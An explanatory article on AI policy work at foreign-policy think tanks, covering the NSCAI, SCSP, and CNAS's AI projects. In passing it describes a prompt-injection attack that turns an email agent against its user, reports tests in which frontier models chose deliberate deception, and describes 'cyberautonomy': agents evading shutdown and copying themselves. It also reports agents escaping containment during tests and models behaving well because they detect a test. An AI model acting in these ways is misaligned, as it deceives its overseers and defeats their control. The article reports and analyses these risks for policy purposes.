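# AI programs at foreign-policy and national-security think tanks

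## What are foreign-policy and national-security think tanks, and what do they do on AI?

A think tank is a non-profit research body that tries to inform public policy through reports, testimony, events and private advice. Foreign-policy and national-security think tanks do this for the people who run diplomacy, defense and intelligence, including ministers, members of Congress and their staff, generals and civil servants. Many of the best-known are in Washington, and several are in London. Since about 2018 they have added artificial intelligence to older subjects such as nuclear weapons and trade. Their experts now write about AI in weapons, American competition with China, and rules that governments might agree on.

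Scholars have never agreed on a definition of "think tank." In *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States*, James McGann (2016) reviewed existing definitions and found that broad ones include interest groups and government agencies, while narrow ones exclude bodies that everybody calls think tanks. McGann's own definition requires permanence, which rules out temporary commissions, but allows ties to a party, a university or a government. It covers seven types of body, sorted by strategy and funding source. McGann classed the Council on Foreign Relations and the Carnegie Endowment as "autonomous and independent," but added that autonomy does not make an institution objective or nonpartisan.

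Think tanks are easy to confuse with university research centers. Think-tank staff choose questions because they want to change a policy, while university researchers can study a question for its own sake. Think-tank staff also promote their findings to officials and newspapers more aggressively than most universities would like. The two categories overlap, however. By McGann's count, more than half of all think tanks belong to universities, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) was part of Georgetown University from 1962 to 1987.

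A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) works under agreement with a US government sponsor. According to MITRE's *FFRDCs* (2025), the center gets special access to government data, and in exchange it must stay free of conflicts of interest and may not compete with industry for government work. The Institute for Defense Analyses manages three FFRDCs, according to its *What Are FFRDCs?* An ordinary think tank has no guaranteed access to such data, but it is freer to choose its subjects and donors. RAND falls between the two. McGann counted it as a think tank even though nearly all its revenue came from government contracts.

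The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Carnegie Endowment take no institutional positions. Because of this rule, and because CNAS does not lobby, three CNAS staff members answered a 2026 government consultation on AI in their own names. "CNAS recommends" therefore usually refers to the views of a few named people there, and their colleagues may disagree. An advocacy group, by contrast, argues for a position as an organization. *CEI Comments on NIST's Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, submitted to the same consultation, gives the view of the whole Competitive Enterprise Institute and describes it as a research and advocacy organization with a free-market perspective.

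### The main institutions

- Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in Washington in 2007, and CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions* put its size at 45 to 50 full-time employees.
- CSIS, also in Washington, is several times larger, with more than 275 full-time staff, and since 2026 its chief executive has been General Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
- Brookings is more than a century old and works on the American economy and democratic institutions as well as on security abroad.
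- The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace dates from 1910 and has more than 200 experts, some of them at centers in Beirut, Berlin, Brussels, New Delhi and East Asia.
- The Atlantic Council, which dates from 1961, argues for American leadership through alliances.
- The Council on Foreign Relations, in *About CFR*, describes itself as first of all a membership organization; it also runs a think tank and publishes the magazine *Foreign Affairs*.
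- The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) began in October 2021 under Ylli Bajraktari, formerly executive director of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and makes recommendations on American competitiveness in AI and other technologies.
- Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, grew out of the Paris Peace Conference of 1919, as did the Council on Foreign Relations, according to the archive catalogue of SOAS, a London university.
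- The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London institute for defense and security, has written with SCSP on how soldiers and machines can work in teams.
- The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), also in London, is best known for *The Military Balance*, a yearly count of the world's armed forces.

### What they produce, and for whom

The traditional think-tank product is the long report, in which one author or a small team works through a problem in detail for specialist officials, other researchers and the journalists who cover them. Few senior officials have time to read one, so the same authors also write short briefs. Think Tank Lab's *Cheatsheet* (2025), a guide to think-tank formats, lists policymakers and their advisers as the readers of a policy brief, and feedback and citations in policy as its measures of success. Think tanks also need to respond quickly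 to events. The Commerce Department issued a rule on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips on November 16, 2026, and CNAS soon published a short commentary on it in its "Insights" series, alongside full reports on nuclear weapons and munitions.

Experts who testify before a congressional committee answer members' questions on the record. Much of think tanks' contact with Congress is less formal. Brookings holds a monthly lunch event on Capitol Hill for congressional staff, gives open and closed briefings, and offers technical help on request. Responses to government consultations have fewer readers, mainly the officials about to write a rule or standard, although anyone can usually read them on a public docket.

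Think tanks recruit former officials, executives and academics to task forces and commissions that agree on recommendations. The members' reputations are meant to persuade leaders who would ignore a single researcher. CSIS credits one of its panels, in 1985, with leading to the Goldwater-Nichols legislation that reorganized the US Defense Department, though many other people also wanted the reform. Think tanks also run war games, in which players take the parts of governments and commanders and act out a crisis move by move. CSIS researchers ran a series on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2022 and 2023, and the results reached the press and policymakers as well as military planners.

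Some of the work is aimed at foreign governments. Official talks between governments are called Track I. In Track II dialogues, experts and former officials from different countries meet unofficially, try out ideas that no serving diplomat could yet put forward, and report back to their own governments. McGann listed providing neutral ground for such meetings among the regular roles of think tanks.

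Private briefings are the hardest think-tank output for outsiders to judge, because they may leave no public text. They can be for a minister, a committee's staff or a company. CNAS invites corporate partners to strategy discussions with government and military leaders, and invites the supporters on its Council to private discussions with national-security leaders. Chatham House runs more than 300 private and public events a year, according to the *Chatham House* entry in Knowledge4Policy, a European Commission directory.

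### An example: the CNAS reply on AI agents

On January 8, 2026, the US government published a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. It came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with little human direction. In practice, it consists of at least one AI model plus software that gives the model tools, such as a web browser or an email account. CAISI asked how to make agents secure, set a March 9 deadline for replies, and promised to post them.

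CNAS answered on the last day with the 17-page *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026). Ben Hayum was a research assistant, Janet Egan the deputy director of the center's technology program, and Caleb Withers a research associate. They thanked six people for comments, including Paul Scharre, the center's director of studies.

Their central point was that an organization using an agent has to trust the agent's judgment, while with ordinary software it only has to trust that the program will run as written. Engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines of code and repair them. An agent's behavior comes from billions of numbers its model learned in training, so its developers cannot test every case or be sure that a repair worked. Agents also read material from strangers as they work.

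In one of the paper's examples, an agent has a fixed plan: read Bob's email, write a reply, and send the reply to Bob. Bob's email contains a hidden instruction, known as a prompt injection, to send the reply and the user's calendar to an attacker instead. Fixing the plan in advance does not stop this, because the agent still has to take Bob's address from the email, and the hidden text gives it the wrong one. Separate, ordinary code can stop it by checking each address against a list of approved contacts before anything is sent. The paper conceded that somebody has to write such rules well and that most users won't bother. There is also no simple rule for catching an injection that only corrupts a summary.

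An agent can also do harm without an attacker if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. Hayum and colleagues cited tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, in which several frontier models reasoned their way to deliberate deception. (Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time; those tested, such as OpenAI's o3, have since been overtaken.) Hayum and colleagues saw no promising way to prevent such scheming altogether, and advised developers to keep training against it and to monitor agents in use for whatever remained.

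The reply made a dozen recommendations. Several asked CAISI for research, for instance on whether agents can collude in secret or pass a malicious instruction from one to the next. Others asked for shared infrastructure:

- open standards by which one agent can verify another's identity
- a common vocabulary for abnormal agent behavior
- voluntary guidelines for keeping records of agents' activity for a minimum period, perhaps 30 days.

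The most forward-looking recommendation, made in March 2026, was for CAISI to work out the thresholds for "cyberautonomy", the authors' word for an agent's ability to keep running without human involvement. Such an agent would have to install itself on outside computers, earn money to pay for them, improve itself, evade attempts to shut it down and copy itself to new hardware. The authors judged the minimum abilities "not far off".

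The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* counted more than 80 substantive replies to CAISI, including filings from Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. The most common request was that NIST extend its existing security guidance rather than build a new regime. Many companies, like the CNAS staff, wanted verified agent identities. None of the institute's ten takeaways mentions cyberautonomy, so the CNAS staff may have been fairly isolated on that subject. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, reported for the government that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that worry about those threats is holding back adoption. When so many replies overlap, it is hard to credit any one of them with what an agency does next.

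### Four dangers under one name

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to society. Think-tank authors use the term, or "AI risk", for four different dangers, often without distinguishing between them.

The first is misuse, in which someone deliberately uses AI to do harm, for example by getting advice on making a pathogen. When NIST's request mentioned catastrophic harm, its examples were of this kind: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Governments can respond by limiting access to the most capable models or to compute, the processing power (mostly from specialized chips) needed to train and run them. Export controls on advanced chips are one way to limit access to compute.

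Accidents in military systems can happen without anyone intending harm. Targeting software might label a bus as a missile launcher, and an officer might believe the label. The usual remedies are testing, training and rules about when a human must decide. After an accident, the people in charge can still switch the system off.

Escalation between states can happen even if every machine works as designed. If warnings and responses come at machine speed, leaders have less time to think, and a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead may act first. Hayum and colleagues described the Flash Crash of 2010 as a civilian example of machines reacting to one another. US stocks lost nearly $1 trillion in 15 minutes, partly because of high-frequency trading algorithms. The remedies between states are diplomatic, such as crisis hotlines and agreed limits.

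Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It can happen without an enemy or a war, and a cyberautonomous agent would be an early form of it. The remedies are technical work on alignment, close monitoring, and containment good enough to hold the system during tests. Much of the debate concerns future systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field. The US administration, however, has used "Super Intelligence" since September 2026 to mean all AI.

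These distinctions matter when judging a program's record. The argument that humans must control every nuclear launch is useful for thinking about accidents and escalation, but it has very little bearing on an agent that copies itself to a stranger's server. Real cases can also be hard to categorize. If an agent starts sending files to an unknown address, investigators may not know at first whether an attacker has hijacked it or it is misaligned.

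As of December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. Methods for aligning and monitoring them are still imperfect. Over the summer, four leading developers disclosed that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests.

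## What did the National Security Commission on AI start, and what does its successor do?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary body that advised Congress and the president from 2019 to 2021. McGann's definition of a think tank excludes such commissions, but within a week of NSCAI's closing, its chair, Eric Schmidt, set up and funded a think tank to succeed it, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). SCSP kept the commission's director and more than a dozen of its staff. The commission also left a long list of proposals with cost estimates, which readers can compare with what the government did.

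### How the commission worked

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. The *Preface* to its final report says the law directed it to study competitiveness, research investment, the workforce, ethics and the risks of military use, among other subjects. The law called for a first report by February 2019 and an end to the work by October 2020, according to *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019), from the defense-technology news site C4ISRNET. The commissioners did not start until the spring of 2019, and they published their final report on March 1, 2021.

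Congressional committees appointed twelve of the fifteen members, and the secretaries of defense and commerce appointed the other three. When Schmidt, who had run Google, joined in November 2018, he was still a technical adviser to the board of its parent company, Alphabet, and chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board (C4ISRNET, *House leaders appoint new members to AI commission*, 2018). The vice chair, Robert Work, was a former deputy secretary of defense. Three other members held senior jobs at companies that sell computing to the government: Safra Catz at Oracle, Andy Jassy at Amazon Web Services and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft. The rest included Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the former communications regulator Mignon Clyburn, and Jason Matheny of Georgetown University, who later became president of RAND.

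The commission held five public plenary sessions, about 15 hours in all, and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. It presented this as a commitment to transparency, though the law required some of this openness. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had sued the commission over its obligations.

The NSCAI's staff drafted the laws the commission recommended, a task most advisory bodies leave to Congress. Schmidt said in September 2021 that they had offered Congress "a hundred pages of legislation that they could just pass", and CNBC (2022) found that some of the commission's language had gone into federal law word for word. The commissioners sent recommendations to Congress as they agreed on them, and several were already in the defense act for fiscal 2021 when the final report appeared.

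### The 2021 final report

The report runs to about 750 pages. Schmidt and Work summarized its message in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, writing that America is "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They called China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications, and took seriously its aim of overtaking the United States within a decade.

Part I of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report*, "Defending America in the AI Era", covers threats, the military, intelligence and the government's own use of AI. The report argues that people alone cannot keep up with AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms or missile attacks, so a country that adopts AI slowly will be unable to defend itself. The commissioners therefore wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. They thought a shortage of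 skilled staff was the biggest obstacle, and proposed a civilian reserve of outside experts and a Digital Service Academy to train government technologists.

Part II, "Winning the Technology Competition", covers the economy that supports the military. It recommends a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, led by the vice president, and easier immigration for skilled workers. It also recommends that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, partly by building factories at home and coordinating export controls on chipmaking equipment with allies.

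The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Funding Recommendation Table* put a price on most of this. The main items, with a few small ones for comparison, were:

| Recommendation | Sum | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI research outside defense | $2 billion a year, doubling annually to $32 billion | fiscal 2022 to 2026 |
| Defense Department AI research | $8 billion a year | by 2025 |
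| A new National Technology Foundation | $1 billion a year, rising to $20 billion | fiscal 2022 to 2026 |
| Chip factories and chip research | about $35 billion in total | mostly fiscal 2022 to 2026 |
| A second National Defense Education Act | $8.2 billion | once |
| Technology for intelligence agencies | $1 billion a year | fiscal 2022 to 2032 |
| Officials responsible for AI in national-security agencies | $21.5 million a year | from fiscal 2022 |
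| Independent testing of AI that could affect people in the US | $1.2 million a year | from fiscal 2022 |

Some of these sums overlap, since part of the non-defense research money would have gone through the new foundation. They were large for the time. Peterson (2021), in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*, compared them with the National AI Initiative Act, which Congress had passed two months earlier. That law aimed for a little more than $1 billion a year across three civilian agencies. The Pentagon was then spending about $1.5 billion a year on AI research.

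### Weapons, testing and accidents

The commission opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the fourth chapter of its report, gives three reasons. First, governments had discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Second, nobody could verify compliance without inspecting the code inside other countries' weapons, which no military would allow. Third, Russia and China would probably sign and cheat, so a ban would mostly bind countries that obey international law.

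The commissioners wanted a human to be accountable for every use of force, but they did not think a human had to approve each step. Once a commander has authorized an attack on a target or group of targets, the machine may carry out the rest alone. How often it needs further approval depends on the setting. A weapon loitering over a city for a long time needs more frequent approval than one underwater, where there are few civilians and conditions change less.

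Critics thought the commission relied too heavily on the first authorization. Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* argued that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose a specific target, and that the commission should have examined more closely how unpredictable weapons would affect civilians. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasted the report with the view, common among arms-control and human-rights groups, that fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to comply with the laws of war. The disagreement is partly about whether approving a group of targets in advance counts as judging each strike.

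The commission was much more cautious about nuclear weapons. It asked the United States to state publicly that only humans can authorize their use, and to press Russia and China to do the same. It conceded that nobody could verify such promises, but reasoned that a government would have less incentive to automate its launch decisions if it believed its rivals had not automated theirs. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review included a commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions.

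The report discusses accidents mostly in its seventh chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*. The commissioners wrote that AI systems are often brittle, meaning that they fail outside the conditions they can handle, and that these limits are hard to know in advance. People also sometimes trust machines too much and sometimes too little. The commissioners recommended continuous testing, monitoring of systems in use, and designs that limit the damage when one component fails. They concluded that existing methods for testing weapons and software were insufficient and that AI needed "an entirely new type" of testing.

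This fits awkwardly with the fourth chapter, where the commissioners judged that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure safe and reliable autonomous weapons. That chapter refers readers to the seventh for improvements in testing, so the commissioners evidently saw the connection, but it is difficult to see how they could be so confident if the right tests did not yet exist. *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023), a National Academies study for the Air Force, responded to the call for new methods.

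These chapters deal mainly with military accidents and escalation between states. The commission wanted government to catch flaws in time to prevent "inadvertent disasters", but its remedies depend on someone still being able to intervene.

### What became of three recommendations

The proposal with the largest annual cost largely failed. It called for the government to spend $16 billion a year on AI research outside defense by fiscal 2025, and eventually $32 billion. According to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, the government spent about $3.3 billion, roughly a fifth of the 2025 target. The Atlantic Council found that funding had been flat at around that level for four years. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized more money for science agencies, but Congress has to appropriate money separately, and it appropriated much less than the act authorized.

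Private investment grew sharply in the meantime, to more than $109 billion in 2024. CSIS argued that public money was nonetheless necessary because companies underinvest in early work that brings them little short-term profit, such as research on how AI models reach their outputs. But it doubted that the original target was still feasible.

A second recommendation, for shared public computing, has done somewhat better. The commissioners worried that only a few big companies would be able to afford the most advanced research, so they wanted a National AI Research Resource to give academics and small firms access to computing power and data. In January 2021, Congress had already ordered a task force to plan one, under a provision now in the U.S. Code as *National AI Research Resource Task Force*. The commission's final report asked for $30 million to start carrying out the plan. Two years later,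 the task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, as FedScoop reported in *National AI Task Force seeks $2.6B from Congress for research and development*.

The National Science Foundation opened a pilot version of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. A permanent version has taken longer. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, has a section on the resource, which suggests that its supporters still want Congress to give it more secure backing.

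The commission asked for about $35 billion for chips, including $15 billion in grants to build factories. The 2022 act provided more than $50 billion for the semiconductor industry, including $39 billion in manufacturing incentives. It is unclear how much of this resulted from the commission's work. Congress had authorized chip programs before the final report came out, and their backers were already pushing for the money. A shortage of chips for cars had made the problem obvious, and President Biden had voiced support for spending tens of billions. The Tech Transparency Project, a group that investigates technology companies, said in *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* that Schmidt and his associates had played a major role in shaping the law and that his network of investments could benefit from it.

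### How SCSP carries on the work

The commission closed on October 1, 2021. Four days later Schmidt announced SCSP, whose board included CNAS co-founder Michèle Flournoy, former deputy national security adviser Nadia Schadlow, and Work, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project (2021). SCSP's chief executive, Ylli Bajraktari, had been chief of staff to national security adviser H.R. McMaster and had served under Work at the Pentagon. Mac Thornberry, the congressman who had appointed Schmidt to the commission, joined SCSP's advisers after leaving office. In 2022 all of SCSP's money came from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation.

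SCSP's name refers to the Special Studies Project of the 1950s, which Nelson Rockefeller started and Henry Kissinger directed. Its panels of prominent Americans wrote reports on Cold War defense, foreign policy, the economy and education. Schmidt admired Kissinger and co-wrote a book about AI with him. SCSP also set up six panels, on foreign policy, intelligence, defense, the economy, society and future technology platforms. Since 2024 it has held the AI+ Expo in Washington, a free conference and trade fair where companies and government agencies show their technology. The expo reaches far more people than most think tanks reach with their reports.

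SCSP continued the substance of the commission's work. Its first report, in September 2022, proposed a new government body to coordinate work with the private sector, perhaps modeled on the National Security Council. This was very similar to the commission's idea for a Technology Competitiveness Council. In a paper on research funding, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2024) credited resource-rich American firms such as OpenAI and Google with giving the United States a strong advantage. But it warned that the Chinese government was trying to close the gap by raising research spending, subsidizing computing power and supplying companies with data.

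SCSP was initially unfriendly to regulation. EPIC quoted an early SCSP blog post that described rules meant to protect people from AI as the product of "FOMO" (fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling".

Schmidt has since personally taken a more cautious position on the most advanced AI. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued against a government crash program to build superintelligence first, because a rival would see it as a threat to its survival and might sabotage it. In 2021 Schmidt and Work had written that America "must win" the AI competition with China. *Superintelligence Strategy* still called for the United States to compete hard, especially in chips, but treated an outright bid for dominance as dangerous.

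*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) discusses government oversight of AI after a shutdown that June. It presents Rasser's own views, not SCSP policy. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30. The order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Andy Jassy, a former NSCAI commissioner who now runs Amazon, had passed the finding to the treasury secretary.

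Rasser complained that the government had no trusted procedure for checking such a claim and no remedy milder than an export ban. He proposed an AI security review agency, created by law, with emergency powers and safeguards against capture by industry. He answered the objection that companies would capture it anyway by arguing that one company's unchecked claim about another had just decided what the government did, and that this was already a kind of capture. His reply is persuasive about the need for a procedure, but it doesn't show that a new agency would resist political pressure any better than the Commerce Department did.

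### The dispute over commercial interests

Critics had made a similar complaint about the commission itself. Schmidt invested in Beacon, a logistics start-up that uses AI, five months after his appointment. CNBC counted more than 50 investments in AI companies by Schmidt and entities connected to him while he chaired the commission, which was calling for far more federal spending on AI. Walter Shaub, a former head of the US Office of Government Ethics, called this "absolutely a conflict of interest", though he added that it was technically legal.

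In December 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to ask the defense secretary whether the Pentagon had granted Schmidt any ethics waivers or told him to sell investments or step aside. Warren (2022) cited press reports that Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies, and that his venture capital firm had backed defense contractors. One of those contractors, Rebellion Defense, had been eligible for up to $950 million in Air Force contracts.

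Schmidt's spokesperson replied that he had followed all the rules, and CNBC found no sign that he had broken any. People close to him said he had disclosed his investments to the government at the time, but that disclosure was confidential. EPIC reported that it was 38 pages long, far longer than those of his fellow commissioners, and that the government withheld all of it from a public-records request. The commission's website did not mention his active AI investments.

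A broader defense is that Congress designed the commission to include people from the industry, and a panel without them would have known less about AI. Some of its advice also went against the largest companies. *Accelerating AI Innovation*, the report's eleventh chapter, said that a few firms were deciding the direction of research and that start-ups had too little room to grow. But a public research resource would need a lot of cloud computing, and Amazon and Microsoft, which sell it, both had executives on the commission.

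None of this shows that Schmidt recommended spending in order to profit from it, and the biggest research increase never came. Shaub objected that the public could not judge for itself. Schmidt could have fixed that by publishing his disclosure or by not investing in AI while he was chair. The Tech Transparency Project later added that he had sought business and personal connections with China's AI industry while warning Washington about it, and that he had asked commission staff to help him find people to meet.

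The same question about Schmidt's investments arose at SCSP. In 2022 a person close to him told CNBC that the charity had no relationship to his personal investments, and SCSP had not published a list of them. When he testified to the House the following May, Schmidt (2023) stated on the disclosure form that he had "numerous investments". He named four of the companies he served as a director, officer or adviser, including Rebellion Defense, and listed SCSP among his charities.

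## How did CNAS and CSIS build their AI programs?

Gregory Allen worked on the first AI initiative at CNAS in 2017 and started an AI program at CSIS five years later. CNAS has run a series of AI projects that draw on staff from several of its research programs, while CSIS put most of its AI policy work into one center, which has its own director and is named after a donor.

### CNAS begins with a task force

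Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon planner, had spent a few years at CNAS studying robotics, autonomy and AI in war when he took over its Technology and National Security Program on July 17, 2017. At about the same time, Allen joined as an adjunct fellow, an outside expert with a part-time tie to the institute (Urwitz, 2017, *Paul Scharre Named Director of CNAS Technology and National Security Program*).

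Eight days later CNAS started its Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative under Scharre (Urwitz, 2017, *CNAS Launches Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative*). Its researchers set out to study how AI might shift power between countries, change how wars are fought and make crises more or less stable. They also listed "security dimensions of AI safety" and prospects for international cooperation among their topics, according to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the opening keynote at an all-day summit held under the initiative.

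CNAS then added a task force to the initiative on March 15, 2018. Its co-chairs were Moore and Robert Work, who soon became vice chair of the NSCAI. CNAS (2018) named 14 other members, including executives from Cisco and the arms maker BAE Systems, several computer scientists, and Shivon Zilis of Neuralink and OpenAI. Allen was on the research team.

At the press briefing, which CNAS published as CNAS's *Transcript* (2018), Scharre gave the task force five aims:

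- keep the United States ahead in AI research
- give the government the contracts and staff it needed to use AI
- prepare for malicious uses
- make sure that the government's own uses were safe and lawful
- help the country through the economic disruption.

Scharre's examples of malicious use were Russian bots on Twitter and the Islamic State's homemade drones. In their opening remarks, none of the panelists raised the possibility of people losing control of an AI system. This omission was normal for a security institute in 2018, when the AI systems in question mostly classified images or played games.

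Work already told reporters he believed the country should have a national AI agency, and he compared AI to the Space Race. The task force's corporate partner was SparkCognition, a Texas company whose founder, Amir Husain, was a member. Husain used part of the briefing to describe the company's clients, including Boeing, and its work for the Air Force on AI for decision-making. *Pentagon Wants Silicon Valley's Help on A.I.* (Metz, 2018) described the task force's goal as exploring how the federal government should embrace the technology. A company that sold AI to the military was therefore helping to run a task force on how the government should adopt it, much as technology executives did at the national commission a year later.

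Work expected the task force to take 18 months. It lasted until 2023, according to CNAS's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security (2018–2023)*. CNAS (2021) announced a new co-chair, Sarah Sewall of IQT, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. By then the task force had 31 members besides its chairs and executive director. They came from OpenAI, Google, Lockheed Martin and several consulting firms, but also from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI.

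CNAS now has an AI Leadership Forum that looks very much like the task force's successor. Ten of its 25 members served on the task force, including Work, Sewall and Scharre. CNAS also lists staff of Nvidia, Google, Amazon Web Services, Meta and Anthropic among the members. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, chairs the forum.

### The stability project

The task force focused mostly on American strength. A second project in the same initiative, the Artificial Intelligence and International Stability Project, dealt with what might go wrong between countries that all wanted that strength. It ran for two years on a grant from Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment. Its staff held workshops and commissioned papers from outside authors, hoping to start a field of study on AI and international security.

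CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Stability Project* lists papers on machine learning in nuclear communications, on tricking military AI with false inputs, and on AI that learns to deceive. The papers date from about 2019, since one author wrote about publication norms just before OpenAI released the full version of its language model GPT-2. The project's organizers warned of a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each military fields unreliable systems because it fears its rivals will do so first. The project led to a report on confidence-building measures, which are steps, such as sharing information, that rivals take to avoid a war neither wants.

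CNAS remained concerned about racing long after the grant ended. This concern also helped it discuss AI safety in terms that defense officials already used. Generals care about faulty systems partly because an adversary may misread what those systems do.

### From "Safety and Stability" to "Security and Stability"

On August 17, 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, CNAS started a multi-year project on AI safety and stability with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. It assigned the project to five research programs: technology, defense, the Indo-Pacific, transatlantic security, and energy and economics (CNAS 2022). Scharre described AI as "powerful but brittle". The concern was that militaries would adopt systems that failed in unexpected ways.

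CNAS has since renamed the project "AI Security and Stability". The change came at some point in the 40 months before December 18, 2025, when CNAS (2025) announced three appointments to the project under its new name. In March 2025, *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri and Depp, 2025) mentioned a center-wide, multi-year initiative on the "risks and opportunities" of AI for national security but used neither name, so the date remains fairly open. The December announcement does not explain the new name, and connecting it with politics in Washington would be a guess.

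The agenda is more informative than the title. The right-hand column below follows CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*.

| Subject | August 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers from AI itself | Anticipate, prevent and limit catastrophic AI failures | Understand and reduce risks from advanced AI, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, misalignment, loss of control and US-China competition |
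| Military AI | Improve the Pentagon's processes for safe, secure and trusted AI | Much the same |
| Compute | Understand and shape ways to govern compute | The same, with the added aim of preserving American advantage |
| China | No separate line | Understand how Chinese leaders make decisions on AI and stability |
| Economic policy | No separate line | Advise on using American economic tools to shape how AI develops and spreads |

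The project kept safety on its agenda after dropping the word from its name. The later agenda lists misalignment and loss of control, while the 2022 announcement used only the broad phrase "catastrophic AI failures". But these are now two items in a long list under one of five headings, and both of the new headings concern competition or economic power. A reader could reasonably see this as either broadening the project or diluting it.

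The reasons for concern also changed. In 2022 CNAS stressed that AI was unreliable. The later text opens by describing AI systems as close to overtaking human experts in mathematics, coding and science, and in mathematics they have since gone further. Better testing helps more with a brittle targeting program than with a capable agent that ignores its instructions, which may behave well because it has detected the test.

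The later text lists four participating programs instead of five, leaving out transatlantic security. CNAS's staff list from around the turn of 2026 still included that program's director, Andrea Kendall-Taylor, among the project's experts, but a later list omits her. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still funds the project.

### New appointments and the AI Policy Lab

The Defense Program had meanwhile started its own AI initiative. On March 10, 2025, CNAS (2025) announced that it would study how the United States and its allies could use AI and autonomous weapons in future wars, and what technical and policy changes they would need. Stacie Pettyjohn, the program's director, spoke of gaining an advantage in speed and decision-making. This emphasis was closer to the 2018 task force's than to the stability project's.

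The initiative's first publication, however, was a brief on how the Pentagon should test military AI, and CNAS also lists it under the Security and Stability project. The same research could serve both an initiative about winning wars and a project about preventing accidents, since commanders and safety researchers both want weapons that work. This overlap makes the projects hard to separate, and anyone counting CNAS's publications on safety would have to decide whether to include this one.

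The three who joined in December 2025 were Daniel Remler from the State Department, James Sanders from the research group Epoch AI, and Liam Epstein, who had organized courses on AI safety and biosecurity while at Cambridge. In November 2026, Remler was still a senior fellow, but Sanders had become an adjunct and Epstein was no longer listed among the AI researchers.

CNAS opened its AI Policy Lab on November 10, 2026. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, it called the lab "a major expansion" of its AI work. CNAS plans to use the lab for more research and as a meeting place for companies, researchers and national-security officials. CNAS's *AI Policy Lab* states that the lab's purpose is to bring together the institute's knowledge of technology, defense, world regions and economic security. Its broad aims are to gain the benefits of AI, manage the risks and make sure that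 democracies lead.

The research team includes 26 people, among them Scharre and the directors of the technology, defense and economics programs. Half are adjuncts, whose main jobs are usually elsewhere. One of them, Michael Sellitto, is head of global affairs at Anthropic. Adjuncts give the lab access to experts whom a think tank could not afford to employ full-time, but far fewer than 26 people can work on a report full-time. CNAS does not name a funder on the lab's page.

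So far the lab looks more like a new way of presenting CNAS's work than a new department. It opened with nine featured publications, six from the technology program, two from economics and one from defense. At least one of them, Ben Hayum's *Sovereign Agents*, on the agents that escaped from tests, came out before the lab opened, on November 3. The older AI Security and Stability project evidently continues alongside the lab, since one associate fellow still has its name in her title. The lab is less than a month old, so it is too early to tell whether it will add much research of its own.

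### CSIS builds a center

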